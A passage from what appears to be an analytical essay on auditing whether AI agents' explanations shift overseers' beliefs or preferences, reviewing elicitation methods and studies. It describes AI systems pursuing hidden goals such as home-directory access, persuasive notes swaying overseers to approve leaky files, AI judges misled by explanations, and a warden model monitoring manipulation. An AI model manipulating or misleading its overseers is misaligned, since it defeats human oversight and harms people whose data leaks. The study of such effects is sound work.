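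Wrong assumptions about beliefs can also make people seem not to care. Manski found that researchers who wrongly assume that young people consider their own ability when estimating the returns to education may conclude that young people don't care about those returns. Similarly, an auditor who wrongly assumes that overseers know how often an agent leaks data could mistake their ignorance of the risk for indifference to it.

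### The audit step by step

Suppose an organisation wants to know how an agent's notes affect the people who approve its file transfers. It collects past requests and opens every file, so that it knows which ones contained raw rows. It then takes these steps:

1. Show each overseer a request without the agent's answer or note. Ask for the probability that the file contains raw rows, for how many completed errands would make up for one breach, and for a verdict.
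2. Assign overseers at random to two groups. Show one group only the agent's answer, "safe to send", and show the other group the answer with the note.
3. Ask all the questions again.
4. Compare how much the answers changed in the two groups.

The number of errands in step 1 is *L*/*b*. The question should describe the breach in full ("the raw rows reach the auditor and go no further").

The group that sees only the answer is necessary because the answer alone would change some people's beliefs. People also revise their own answers simply because they are asked twice. In *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2021) point out that participants who receive no information may still move towards the truth because they think harder the second time or mistyped their first answer.

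Random assignment should be by person rather than by request. Otherwise overseers could apply lessons from the notes to requests without notes, as participants did in the investment game run by Bauer and colleagues.

Haaland and colleagues also explain why the investigator should ask for numbers. People disagree about what counts as "very low", and verbal scales are crude. An overseer could answer "unlikely" both times even if their estimate fell from 20% to 8%.

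### Paying for honest probabilities

The most common proper scoring rule is the quadratic one. With a maximum of £10, it pays:

£10 × [1 − (outcome − report)²]

The outcome is 1 if the file contains raw rows and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows what an overseer who believes the risk is 20% can expect to earn from different reports.

| Reported risk | Payment if the file is clean | Payment if it contains raw rows | Expected payment |
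|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £10.00 | £0.00 | £8.00 |
| 10% | £9.90 | £1.90 | £8.30 |
| 20% | £9.60 | £3.60 | £8.40 |
| 30% | £9.10 | £5.10 | £8.30 |
| 50% | £7.50 | £7.50 | £7.50 |

Overseers maximise their expected payment by reporting their true belief, whatever it is. If *p* is the overseer's probability and *q* is the one they report, the expected payment is £10 × [1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²]. The overseer controls only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and reduces the payment otherwise.

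Not every proper scoring rule is suitable for measuring beliefs. Guo and colleagues show how to derive one from any decision problem, using the example of a physician deciding whether to do a biopsy. Their rule scores a reported probability by the value of the decision it implies. If the threshold for a biopsy is 10%, reports of 1% and 9% imply the same decision and get the same score. Auditors need to tell those beliefs apart, and the quadratic rule rewards people for reporting the difference.

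However, the reward for precision is small. Suppose an overseer reads explanation A and comes to believe that the risk is 1/13, but repeats their earlier answer of 20% to seem consistent. Repeating it costs them an expected 15p out of £10.

Risk aversion is another problem. The quadratic rule assumes that people maximise their average earnings, but many would accept a lower average for a safer payment, which they can get by reporting a probability closer to 50%. For example, someone who values money by its square root would report about 26% when they believe 20%, and about 14% when they believe 1/13. The investigator would then understate the change in belief, measured in log odds, by more than a quarter. They would also see someone with a 10% threshold approve a file at a reported risk of 14%, and might wrongly infer that the threshold had moved.

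One solution is to reward more accurate reports with a higher chance of winning a fixed prize, so that a risk-averse person can't get a safer payment by misreporting. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested this method with students who could win $8. The researchers told students the probability that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report that probability. If it was 80%, reporting 80% gave an 84% chance of winning, reporting 70% gave an 83% chance, and reporting 60% gave an 80% chance.

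Many participants who saw how their report affected their chances gave a false report, usually one closer to 50%. Those who did not see this gave far fewer false reports, with no systematic bias. An earlier version of the paper, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), gives an error rate of over 40% with full information and finds that only 15% of participants consistently told the truth.

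Danz and colleagues also showed that such errors can change a study's conclusions. They twice repeated an experiment that had found men more overconfident than women. The gap reappeared when participants did not have the details of the payment rule and disappeared when they did. An audit could miss a real difference between its two groups in the same way. Haaland and colleagues therefore recommend telling people only that honest answers are in their best interest, and giving the mathematics to those who ask.

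Paying overseers for accurate answers may also change how they work. Haaland and colleagues cite a study in which payment had about the same effect as suggesting that people look up the answer online. If overseers can open the file, a bonus could lead them to inspect it more closely, and their answers would then reflect how thoroughly they can inspect files rather than what they already believed. The reviewed evidence suggests that payment makes little difference for most topics, though it does reduce partisan bias in answers about politics. An overseer who has already approved a file may have a similar motive to understate the risk, because a low estimate makes the approval look sensible.

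A personal stake in the outcome distorts reports whether the overseer is paid in money or in chances of a prize. The overseer who would lose a week's pay over a bad file would value either payment twice as much after that loss, so they do best to report a 1/3 chance that the file is bad when they believe the chance is 1/5. Bets produce the same error. The investigator should instead ask about files that somebody else approved.

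Many people also round their answers. An overseer who believes the probability of harm is 1/13 might report 5% or 10%. If the overseer started at 20%, the odds of harm would seem to have fallen by a factor of 4.75 or 2.25, when they actually fell by a factor of 3. Asking how many of 1,000 such files would contain raw rows encourages finer answers. Manski suggests letting people give a range of probabilities if they can't honestly give a single one.

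### Asking for a verdict at a known risk

Overseers may find it hard to say how many errands are worth one breach, and they may be reluctant to admit that a breach no longer bothers them. The *known-probability test* measures this trade-off from their verdicts instead. It follows Schmeidler, Karni and Vind's proposal to ask people what they would prefer if they knew the probabilities.

The investigator assembles 100 files, 15 of which contain raw rows, and tells the overseer so. The overseer has to approve or reject a file drawn at random, without opening it. At a 15% risk, the odds of harm are 3/17, and the approval rule gives these verdicts:

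| Overseer | *L* (*b* = 1) | Approval threshold | Odds × *L* at a 15% risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either explanation | 9 | 10% | 1.59 | Reject |
| After explanation A | 9 | 10% | 1.59 | Reject |
| After explanation B | 3 | 25% | 0.53 | Approve |

Explanation A lowered the overseer's estimate for report.csv, which doesn't matter for a file drawn from this batch. Explanation B still has an effect because it made breaches in general seem less serious.

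Asking for a verdict at only one stated risk can miss smaller changes. If an explanation lowers *L* from 9 to 6, the threshold rises from 10% to about 14%, and the overseer still rejects at 15%. Asking for verdicts at 5%, 8%, 12%, 15%, 20% and 30% would locate the threshold more precisely. Someone who approves at 12% but rejects at 15% has an *L*/*b* between 5.7 and 7.3.

The test works only if overseers believe the stated risk. Suppose the investigator had said only that "files like report.csv" carry a 15% risk. An overseer who trusted the agent's note might think the real figure was lower and approve, which would look like a change in preference. Counting the bad files in a set and drawing a file from it at random leaves less room for such doubts. People may also treat a stated 15% as if it were higher or lower. If they do this to the same extent before and after the explanation, the investigator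 will misjudge both thresholds but can still detect a change between them.

The investigator must also specify the consequences of a breach. The overseer who worried only about competitors cut *L* from 9 to 3 after learning about the auditor's contract, so would approve at 15%, just like the overseer who read explanation B. To tell them apart, the investigator can add that a breach has an even chance of reaching competitors. The overseer who learned about the contract then returns to *L* = 9 and rejects, while the overseer who read explanation B, and now minds such leaks less, still approves.

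Verdicts on invented files have no consequences for the overseer. The organisation could change this by promising to use each person's answers to decide which real requests that person will see and which ones it will block automatically.

### Varying several features at once

*L* combines everything an overseer dislikes about a breach, so its value doesn't show which concern an explanation affected. In a choice experiment, the investigator randomly varies several features of a request and estimates how much each one matters. Overseers might rule on 20 invented requests that differ in the stated risk, the data in the file, the recipient and the deadline.

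Investigators can measure the effect of each other feature against the effect of the stated risk. Suppose that adding suppliers' bank details to a file lowers approvals as much as tripling the odds of harm does. By the approval rule, bank details then triple *L*/*b*. If they lower approvals only as much as doubling the odds does among people who read the agent's notes, the notes have made bank details matter less. This comparison also keeps investigators from mistaking carelessness for indifference, because a tired overseer responds less to every feature, including the risk.

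Political scientists have used this method to study which immigrants people would admit. Haaland and colleagues cite evidence that answers in such experiments predict real behaviour well. But they warn that changing one feature can alter what people believe about the other features. Describing an immigrant as "not motivated to find work" may lead people to think that person is less likely to fit in culturally. In an audit, a file with bank details might make an overseer suspect that someone has hijacked the agent. Stating the overall risk for every request reduces this problem.

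Invented requests leave out details that would matter in practice, so an overseer may not know what they would do. Blass, Lach and Manski (2008), in *Using Elicited Choice Probabilities to Estimate Random Utility Models*, studied how people value reliable electricity by asking them the chance that they would make each choice. An overseer could similarly report a 70% chance of approving a request, which conveys uncertainty that a yes would omit.

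### Dividing the effect

With both measurements, an investigator can estimate how much of a change came from beliefs and how much from preferences. The approval rule multiplies the odds of harm by *L*/*b*, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

ln(product before / product after) = ln(odds before / odds after) + ln(*L*/*b* before / *L*/*b* after)

The first term on the right is the change in belief, and the second is the change in preference.

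Suppose an explanation lowers *p* from 0.20 to 0.111 and *L* from 9 to 6, while *b* stays at 1. The odds fall from 0.25 to 0.125, so the product falls from 2.25 to 0.75, as it did after explanations A and B. The logarithm of the product falls by ln 3, or 1.10. The change in belief accounts for ln 2 (0.69) of this, or about 63%, and the change in preference accounts for ln 1.5 (0.41), or about 37%.

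This division is an illustration derived from the approval rule, and no published standard prescribes it. Because it uses logarithms, the result doesn't depend on which change the investigator counts first. Without logarithms, changing the odds first would take the product from 2.25 to 1.125, so the odds would account for 75% of the total fall. Changing *L* first would take it from 2.25 to 1.5, leaving 50% for the odds.

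The investigator should then subtract any change in the group that saw only the AI's answer. If the odds in that group fell from 0.25 to 0.225, the answer accounts for 0.11 of the change in belief. The explanation then accounts for 0.59 in belief and 0.41 in preference, which is closer to an even split.

Percentages stop making sense when the two changes have opposite effects. An explanation might halve the odds of harm while doubling *L*, for example by showing that a breach is unlikely but would ruin a supplier. The product stays at 2.25 and the overseer still rejects. The investigator should report both terms (+0.69 and −0.69), because looking only at verdicts would suggest that the explanation had no effect.

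The figures also help detect mistakes. If an overseer still reports a 20% risk and an *L* of 9 but approves the file, neither a changed belief nor a changed preference explains the approval. The overseer may have been tired, or one of the two measurements may be wrong. Answers of 0% and 100% need separate treatment because their log odds are infinite.

### Lessons from information experiments

In an *information-provision experiment*, economists give a random group of people a fact and measure how their beliefs and choices change. Haaland and colleagues review dozens of these experiments. In one, participants learned about social mobility in their country, and their estimate of the chance that a poor child stays poor rose by 9.7 percentage points, but their views on policy barely changed on average. Another made people 12 points more likely to believe that income inequality had increased,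 but had little effect on the policies they supported. In a third, beliefs and attitudes changed by similar amounts. People became 17% of a standard deviation more optimistic about how low-skilled immigration affects jobs and 14% of a standard deviation more favourable towards it.

These policy views are largely instrumental preferences, so they should respond to facts about what a policy does. They often change less than beliefs do, so an auditor shouldn't infer a change in fundamental preferences just because an explanation contained a striking fact.

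The experiments also suggest a way to tell whether people learned something or were only reminded of it. People whose first estimates were furthest from the truth have the most to learn, so their answers should change the most. If an agent's note gives the true rate of breaches as 8%, overseers who had guessed 30% should revise their estimates more than those who had guessed 10%. If both groups become equally lenient, the note probably influenced them in some way other than by informing them.

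Participants often revise beliefs that the researchers didn't set out to change. In one experiment, information about inflation also changed people's expectations of economic growth. A note about report.csv could likewise make the overseer think that auditors rarely leak data, which would lower *L* without any change in values. The investigator should therefore ask the overseer about the file, the likely consequences of a breach, and the agent's reliability.

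*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which only some participants knew how accurate an AI adviser was. All participants were paid to identify the one honest contestant among three in transcripts of a 1950s television show. They then saw the AI's guesses, which were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and could switch to them. When the AI was right only 20% of the time, participants who didn't know its accuracy did worse than they had on their own, but those who knew it avoided this loss.

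The researchers also asked participants how accurate they expected the AI to be, and concluded that people relied too much on the weaker advisers because they overestimated the advisers' accuracy. Participants earned money for correct answers whether or not they knew the AI's accuracy, so a mistaken belief is the natural explanation. An organisation could run the same check on its overseers by telling half of them how often the agent is wrong.

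None of the oversight experiments by Hossain, Jain, Recchia or Wang and their colleagues recorded both how likely overseers thought an error was and how much they minded it. To measure both, an organisation would have to combine methods that economists developed for other purposes, and should try them on a small group first.

### Clues from ordinary decisions

Sometimes an investigator has only records of past decisions. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe patterns that would favour one kind of influence over the other.

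If messages work by changing beliefs, they should have less effect on people who already know the subject. In a study of advertising for a new yogurt, one extra advert a week had the same effect as a 10-cent price cut among households that had never bought the yogurt. Among households that had bought it before, the advert's effect was a fifth as large and not statistically significant. Likewise, if an agent's notes work by changing beliefs, they should have less influence on reviewers who have inspected hundreds of its files. But experienced reviewers may also have firmer views on how much a breach matters, so a smaller effect on them would be only weak evidence that the notes work by changing beliefs.

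Rational people should also discount a biased source. Financial analysts recommend a company's shares more often when their own employer does business with that company. Large investors ignored these recommendations, while small investors followed them as readily as any others. But the small investors may have followed them because they thought the recommendations were informative. Similarly, an overseer who doesn't discount an agent's self-serving note may be too trusting, and the note may not have changed what they value.

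Avoiding information suggests a role for preferences or social pressure, since people who care only about information have no reason to avoid it if it takes none of their time. When fundraisers left a notice the day before they visited, 10 to 25% fewer households were at home. When the notice included a "Do Not Disturb" box, donations fell by 30%. Overseers who hide an agent's notes may feel pressured by them, or may just want to save time.

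### How the audit itself can mislead

Asking for a probability makes people think about the risk, which busy reviewers may not otherwise do. An audit could therefore find careful weighing that doesn't happen in ordinary work. To check this, the investigator can ask some overseers only for verdicts and compare their approval rates with those of overseers who also give probabilities.

The first round of questions can also affect answers to the second, because people like to appear consistent. Haaland and colleagues cite two studies in which asking about beliefs beforehand made little difference to the measured effect of information. An auditor can test for this by skipping the first round for a random half of each group, or reduce it by asking for a percentage the first time and a number of files the second time.

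Overseers may also report what they think the investigator wants to hear, especially if the investigator is their employer. One test, developed by de Quidt and colleagues, is to tell some participants which answer the researchers expect. If even this open hint barely changes the answers, subtler cues probably had little effect. Such hints have had moderate effects in surveys about the economy, but employees may be more eager to please. Anonymous answers would help, as would wording that doesn't present either verdict as the responsible one.

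Small samples are a particular problem when measuring preferences, which often change less than beliefs. Haaland and colleagues recommend at least 700 people in each group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. Suppose an overseer one standard deviation above average minds a breach 2.7 times as much as the average overseer. With 700 people per group, an investigator would then have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in *L* from 9 to about 7.7. With 20 per group, as in the invoice study by Hossain and colleagues, *L* would have to fall to about 3.7 for the same chance of detection. Measuring preferences both before and after the explanation makes the comparison more precise, so an audit might need fewer people.

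An audit with too few people can easily find a clear change in belief and no significant change in preference. This result doesn't show that the explanation affected only beliefs. If the estimates are compatible with *L* having moved from 9 to anywhere between 5.5 and 12, the auditor should report that range.

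## Finding which part of an explanation had the effect

Asking overseers for probabilities and trade-offs can show whether an agent's notes change their beliefs, preferences or both, but not which part of a note had the effect. Overseers may respond to the facts, to the wording, or just to the presence of a paragraph under the answer. To separate these effects, an organisation can give different overseers different versions of the note. A version made only for comparison is called a *control explanation*.

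Suppose the agent answers "safe to send" and adds that report.csv contains only monthly totals and that any mistake would be a technicality between professionals. The approval rates below are invented.

| Version | What the overseer reads after "safe to send" | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Nothing | 30% |
| Empty | "This answer follows from a review of the relevant information." | 33% |
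| Mismatched | A note about a different file | 28% |
| Reworded | "File contents: monthly totals." | 45% |
| Original | The agent's full note | 55% |

Here, including any note at all adds 3 points, the stated fact adds another 12, and the remark about technicalities adds 10. This subtraction assumes the parts work independently, which may be wrong. For example, the remark might sway only people who already think the file is probably clean.

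The approval rates also don't show whether each part changed overseers' beliefs or their preferences, so the organisation should ask overseers for *p* and *L*/*b* with every version. If the question spells out the consequences of a breach and *L*/*b* falls only with the original note, the remark probably made overseers mind a breach less.

### The same facts in another form

If two forms of an explanation contain the same facts but have different effects, the facts can't account for the difference. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025) compares forms this way and analyzes data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion, and answered again. One group saw no explanation. The others saw how much each fact about the student had mattered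 to the suggestion, shown as a bar chart, a written description or highlighting in the data table.

The table covers cases where the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer.

| Form of explanation | Odds of switching, relative to no explanation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | 1.5 times | 0.6 to 3.4 |
| Bar chart | 4.9 times | 1.2 to 20.7 |
| Text | 6.5 times | 2.0 to 21.7 |

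These are odds ratios, so they overstate how much more often people switched. If 35% of people would switch without an explanation, multiplying their odds by 6.5 would raise that to 78%, a little over twice as many.

The comparison also has a serious flaw, because not all the groups used the same AI. The groups with no explanation and with highlighting were in a first round, where the researchers chose the AI's suggestions in advance and then devised explanations to match. The groups with bar charts and text were in a second round, which used a real predictive model. The large differences are all between rounds, so the change of AI could have caused them. Within each round, there is little sign that the form of explanation mattered. Highlighting did not differ significantly from no explanation, and the intervals for bar charts and text overlap almost completely.

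Spillner and colleagues found better evidence that people often ignored the content. They hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation, and 87% of participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. The AI agreed with everyone's first answer in that case. People may read more closely when the AI disagrees, since they generally spent about half as long on their second answer when it agreed with them. But even when the AI disagreed, text explanations did little to help people without AI experience tell good suggestions from bad ones. They switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong.

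A difference in effect between two forms of an explanation can still come from learning, because some readers understand a sentence better than a chart. An investigator can check this by asking readers in each group what the explanation claimed. If both groups answer equally well but one is more persuaded, understanding doesn't explain the difference. If both forms have the same effect, the content may not be the cause, since seeing any explanation at all may have been enough to produce it.

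### Empty and mismatched explanations

Researchers can test whether the mere presence of an explanation is enough to have an effect by using control explanations with no useful content. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) had 300 people rate ten health statements from −10 (certainly incorrect) to 10 (certainly correct), before and after an AI called each one true or false. Half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict. Another also saw an implausible explanation, which was vague, irrelevant (such as a remark about cats when the statement was about humans) or in favour of a different conclusion. The third group saw the verdict with a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT.

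Averaged over the ten statements, the results were:

| What people saw | Moved towards the AI's verdict | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 57.5% | 24.3% |
| Verdict and implausible explanation | 59.6% | 24.9% |
| Verdict and plausible explanation | 68.8% | 35.2% |

Implausible explanations had almost the same effect as no explanation, so extra text alone seems to have done little. Plausible explanations had a larger effect. On three of the statements that the AI misjudged, most people were right before they saw its verdict. The majority was wrong on all three after seeing the verdict with a plausible explanation, on one after seeing it with an implausible explanation, and on none after seeing the verdict alone.

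Most of the movement happened even without an explanation, so the group that saw only the verdict was needed to separate the explanation's effect from the verdict's. The average for implausible explanations may also hide opposite effects, because a vague explanation offers no evidence, while one that supports the other conclusion offers evidence against the verdict. An auditor should test these two kinds of explanation separately.

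*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which mismatched explanations had a large effect of their own. The judges were 14 AI models, not people, and they graded answers to questions about images. Developers use such models to grade other models' answers. Each judge saw the same image, question and answer with different explanations.

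The judges rejected 29.7% of wrong answers when given an ordinary justification, down from 42.4% without one. They also rejected fewer correct answers. They became more willing to accept answers in general (a more lenient criterion, in signal detection theory), but their average ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones (sensitivity) did not clearly change.

| Explanation | Average change in criterion, compared with no explanation |
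|---|---|
| Ordinary justification | 0.39 more lenient |
| Empty | 0.08 stricter |
| Mismatched | 0.95 stricter |

When judges had called an answer "definitely incorrect", they then accepted it 10% of the time with an empty explanation and 36 to 39% of the time with a plausible one. The 10% is how often they changed their verdicts for no good reason, and the difference shows that the extra text alone did not make them lenient.

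The mismatched explanation, which was about another image, made the judges reject many more correct answers, perhaps because they took the mismatch as a sign that something was wrong with the answer. This makes it a poor baseline. An auditor who compared the ordinary justification only with the mismatched one would report a shift of 1.34, but the shift from no explanation was 0.39.

People may respond differently, since the implausible explanations in the health study did not make them noticeably more sceptical. A more lenient criterion is as ambiguous in these judges as in people.

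Cai and colleagues also tried 41 persuasion techniques. On average, these misled the judges about as much as ordinary justifications did, and the techniques with the most persuasive rhetoric had no greater effect than the others.

### Taking the explanation away

An investigator can remove an explanation, rather than change it, and see which effects remain. *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Franklin, 2022) proposes this to distinguish a *nudge*, which steers a decision without restricting the options, from a *boost*, which improves the person's own ability.

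In Franklin's proposed experiment, doctors look for pneumonia in X-rays. One group works alone, one has an AI tool, and two have the tool with different kinds of explanation. Two weeks later, everyone does the task again without AI, including the group that worked alone, because practice could improve anyone's performance. Doctors who keep their improvement have probably learned something, while those who lose it needed the help. Franklin expects explanations of single predictions to act more like nudges and general explanations of a model to act more like boosts, but offers no data.

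A lasting effect may not be an improvement. In Bauer and colleagues' investment game, people who had seen explanations kept giving gender more weight after the AI was gone. The investigator therefore has to score later decisions against the truth and should calculate sensitivity and criterion separately.

Removing part of an explanation doesn't cleanly separate its effect on beliefs from its effect on preferences either. The claim that report.csv contains only totals shouldn't affect how an overseer judges an unrelated file next week. If an overseer who read the claim is still more lenient then, they may trust the agent more or mind breaches less. Franklin points out that behaviour can shape preferences, so someone who has approved many requests under an agent's influence may come to prefer approving them.

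### Retracting the explanation

The investigator can also tell the overseer that an explanation was false. The retraction has to cancel the claim without adding evidence about the case. Saying that report.csv contains raw rows would add evidence, and everybody with a reason to reject the file would then do so. It is better to say that the agent's note described a different file.

After the retraction, an overseer who read explanation A should raise their estimate of the chance of a breach from 1/13 back to 20%, and reject. Explanation B made no claim about the file, so the retraction gives an overseer who read it no reason to consider a breach worse. With *p* at 0.20 and *L* at 3, they still approve. A verdict that reverts after the retraction therefore suggests that the explanation had changed a belief.

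The inference isn't certain, because a retraction can also reduce trust in the agent. If that loss of trust raises the second overseer's estimate from 20% to 30%, the odds times *L* rise to 1.29 and they also reject, even though they still mind a breach less than they used to.

A verdict that persists after the retraction is harder to interpret. False information often still has some influence on people after they accept that it was false, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. If the retraction brings the overseer who read explanation A back only to 9%, the odds times *L* are 0.89, so they still approve without any change in preference. Overseers may also have thought of their own reasons for approving, or may not want to contradict themselves. After the retraction, the investigator should ask the overseer for a new probability and repeat the known-probability test. An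 overseer who reports 20% but now approves at a known risk of 15% has probably changed their threshold.

### Warning the overseer about persuasion

A warning changes what the overseer knows about the AI without changing the AI's explanation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings with 120 people who each discussed four decisions with an AI: whom to hire, which files to let a coding agent open, which business plan to present, and where to invest. In two of the four conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting access to the user's entire home directory. Some participants had a "warden", a second AI model that read the conversation and could send them private advice but couldn't block anything.

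The warden reduced the AI's rate of achieving its hidden goal from 65.4% to 30.4%. It also made people less likely to reach the right decision with an honest AI, by 8.6 percentage points on average.

If a warning alone removes an explanation's influence, that influence probably depended on the overseer trusting the speaker or not noticing a tactic. But the warden also gave users other information. In one case, it pointed out that access to the home directory would cover all the user's personal files and that a website project did not need that access. A user who then refused may have been responding to this information rather than to the warning. Wachowiak and colleagues measured the warden's effect on users' decisions, but not on their beliefs and preferences about each case. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the warden's presence, its alerts or its advice made the difference.

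One experiment used AI models in place of human users to compare the warden's full messages with a fixed alert that gave no reasons. The full messages lowered the manipulative AI's success rate by 23 points more than the alert did. But the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so the result may not apply to human overseers.

A warden can also influence what people care about. Participants in the investment task were told to maximise their returns, but the warden reinforced some users' wish to avoid the worst outcome and treated an honest AI's emphasis on average returns as possible manipulation. The warden's messages are explanations too, so they need the same controls. An organisation could compare the effects of a fixed alert, an alert with reasons, and alerts about harmless requests.

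### Judging again after trying the thing

An explanation may make someone expect to like something more than they do. In 2005, Bilgic and Mooney compared people's ratings of recommended items after seeing an explanation with their ratings after trying the items. If the rating falls, the explanation probably created a false expectation. If it stays the same, the explanation may have described the item accurately, or it may have changed the person's taste.

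*Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013) reports a similar comparison with musical artists. People rated how likely they were to enjoy an artist after seeing one of several kinds of explanation, then rated the music after listening to it some days later. The two ratings correlated at only 0.17. The kind of explanation that produced the highest ratings before listening did not do so afterwards, and the differences between kinds were no longer significant. These results fit an effect on expectations better than a lasting effect on taste, although people would often guess wrong about unfamiliar music whatever explanation they saw.

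What people say they like can also differ from what they say they will do. *From latent factors to language* (2025) found that explanations made no significant difference to how much people said they liked a recommended film. People who saw explanations generally said they felt inclined to follow the recommendation, but this finding does not cover people who saw none.

An overseer's equivalent of trying the item is seeing what an approval led to. An overseer who accepted that a breach was a technicality might read the supplier's complaint and decide the breach was worse than they had imagined. That would suggest explanation B worked partly by giving them a false picture of a breach. But the supplier bears most of the harm, and many overseers never hear about it.

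### Transcripts of real conversations

Experiments use invented cases, so investigators may also want to study ordinary use. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, and the researchers used Claude models to classify the conversations.

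Their framework separates distorted beliefs from distorted value judgements. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, or it could pressure them, against their own values, into putting economic needs above environmental protection. The researchers also looked for distorted actions, such as when someone lets an AI write a public comment that doesn't reflect their position.

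A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" in each category. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, the ratings mostly measure the potential for distortion. The model also checked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

| Category | What counted as potential | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
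|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms or encourages false beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves value-laden decisions to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The value category therefore doesn't measure changes in preferences. Someone can ask an AI whether they treated a friend badly, accept its answer, and still care about the same things. An AI can also influence a person's values without being asked for a moral judgement. The boundary between categories is also uncertain, since "he is a narcissist" can be a claim about a man's psychology or a condemnation of him.

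On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated everything "mild" would meet it for every conversation that wasn't severe. The small model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. Even rare errors matter at such low rates. Wrongly rating one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe would by itself produce a rate of 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

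They also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average, as did those where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. A thumbs up is therefore poor evidence that an AI hasn't distorted someone's beliefs.

Transcripts record what people typed, which isn't always what they thought. "You're right" can express a new belief, an old one or politeness. Many users in the study wanted confirmation of what they already suspected, and nobody knows what they would have believed if the AI had disagreed. Some users sent messages the AI had written and later wrote that they should have trusted their intuition. They may have felt that the messages betrayed their values, or only been disappointed by the replies. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so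 they would have missed anyone who changed their mind later or without saying so.

Approval logs have the same limits, but an organisation can still search them for the kinds of notes that most often precede bad approvals. It can then test those notes against control versions by measuring overseers' beliefs and preferences.

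## What makes an explanation good if it can change beliefs or preferences

People judge AI explanations by how accurately they report what produced the AI's output (faithfulness), how well they help people predict what the AI will do in new cases, how persuasive or satisfying people find them, and whether they lead people to better decisions. An explanation can meet some of these standards and fail others.

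Suppose an agent calls a file safe whenever the recipient is on an approved list, and never opens the file. For report.csv it writes, "Safe to send, because the auditor is an approved recipient." This note is faithful, and it lets the overseer predict that the agent will call anything addressed to the auditor safe. An overseer who thinks mainly about recipients finds the note convincing and approves, but the file contains raw rows, so the note has led to a worse decision. A more careful overseer would realise from the same note that the agent had not checked the contents, and would ignore its answer.

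Now suppose a separate program, with no access to the agent's reasons, adds the sentence "Column F contains individual invoice numbers." This reveals nothing about why the agent called the file safe, but it helps the overseer reject that claim.

### Predicting what the AI will do

Researchers often test faithfulness through prediction. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) explain in *ALMANACS* that they do this because a fully faithful and complete explanation would let a reader predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. But an explanation can improve predictions without being faithful. A calculus lesson would help someone predict a model that usually answers calculus questions correctly, even if the lesson's author knew nothing about the model. Mills and colleagues therefore used questions without objective answers. They tested four kinds of explanation on two small language models, and on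 average none improved predictions.

Newer models do better on a different test. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave other AI models a question and a model's answer to it, then had them predict the model's answer to a similar question, with and without its explanation. Their score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

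If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, it has gained 10 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 33%. Across 18 models, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

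Such scores also depend on who is predicting and what the researchers ask. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations helped both people and AI judges. The average gain was about 30 percentage points for a weaker AI judge and 15 for a stronger one, which had less room to improve. The two judges also gained most on different kinds of follow-up question.

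Correctly predicting what an AI will say is different from being right about the world. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people predicted how an image classifier would label pictures. When it labelled a barn as a flagpole, for example, the correct prediction was "flagpole". Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the classifier would choose the same label they would. When they were shown example images and highlighting, they predicted more of its mistakes (44.0%, up from 32.5%) but fewer of its correct labels (78.9%, down from 85.3%).

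Overall, the accuracy of people's predictions rose from 49.8% to 55.0%, but the AI was wrong in two-thirds of the test cases. If the effects for right answers and for wrong answers each stayed the same but the AI was wrong only 10% of the time, accuracy would fall from about 80% to 75%. An overseer might still want the explanations, because predicting the AI's mistakes is more useful than predicting its successes.

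### Persuading and satisfying people

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested explanations on people who could not easily check the answers themselves. They asked 125 high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The figures for wrong answers below are calculated from the other two columns.

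| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
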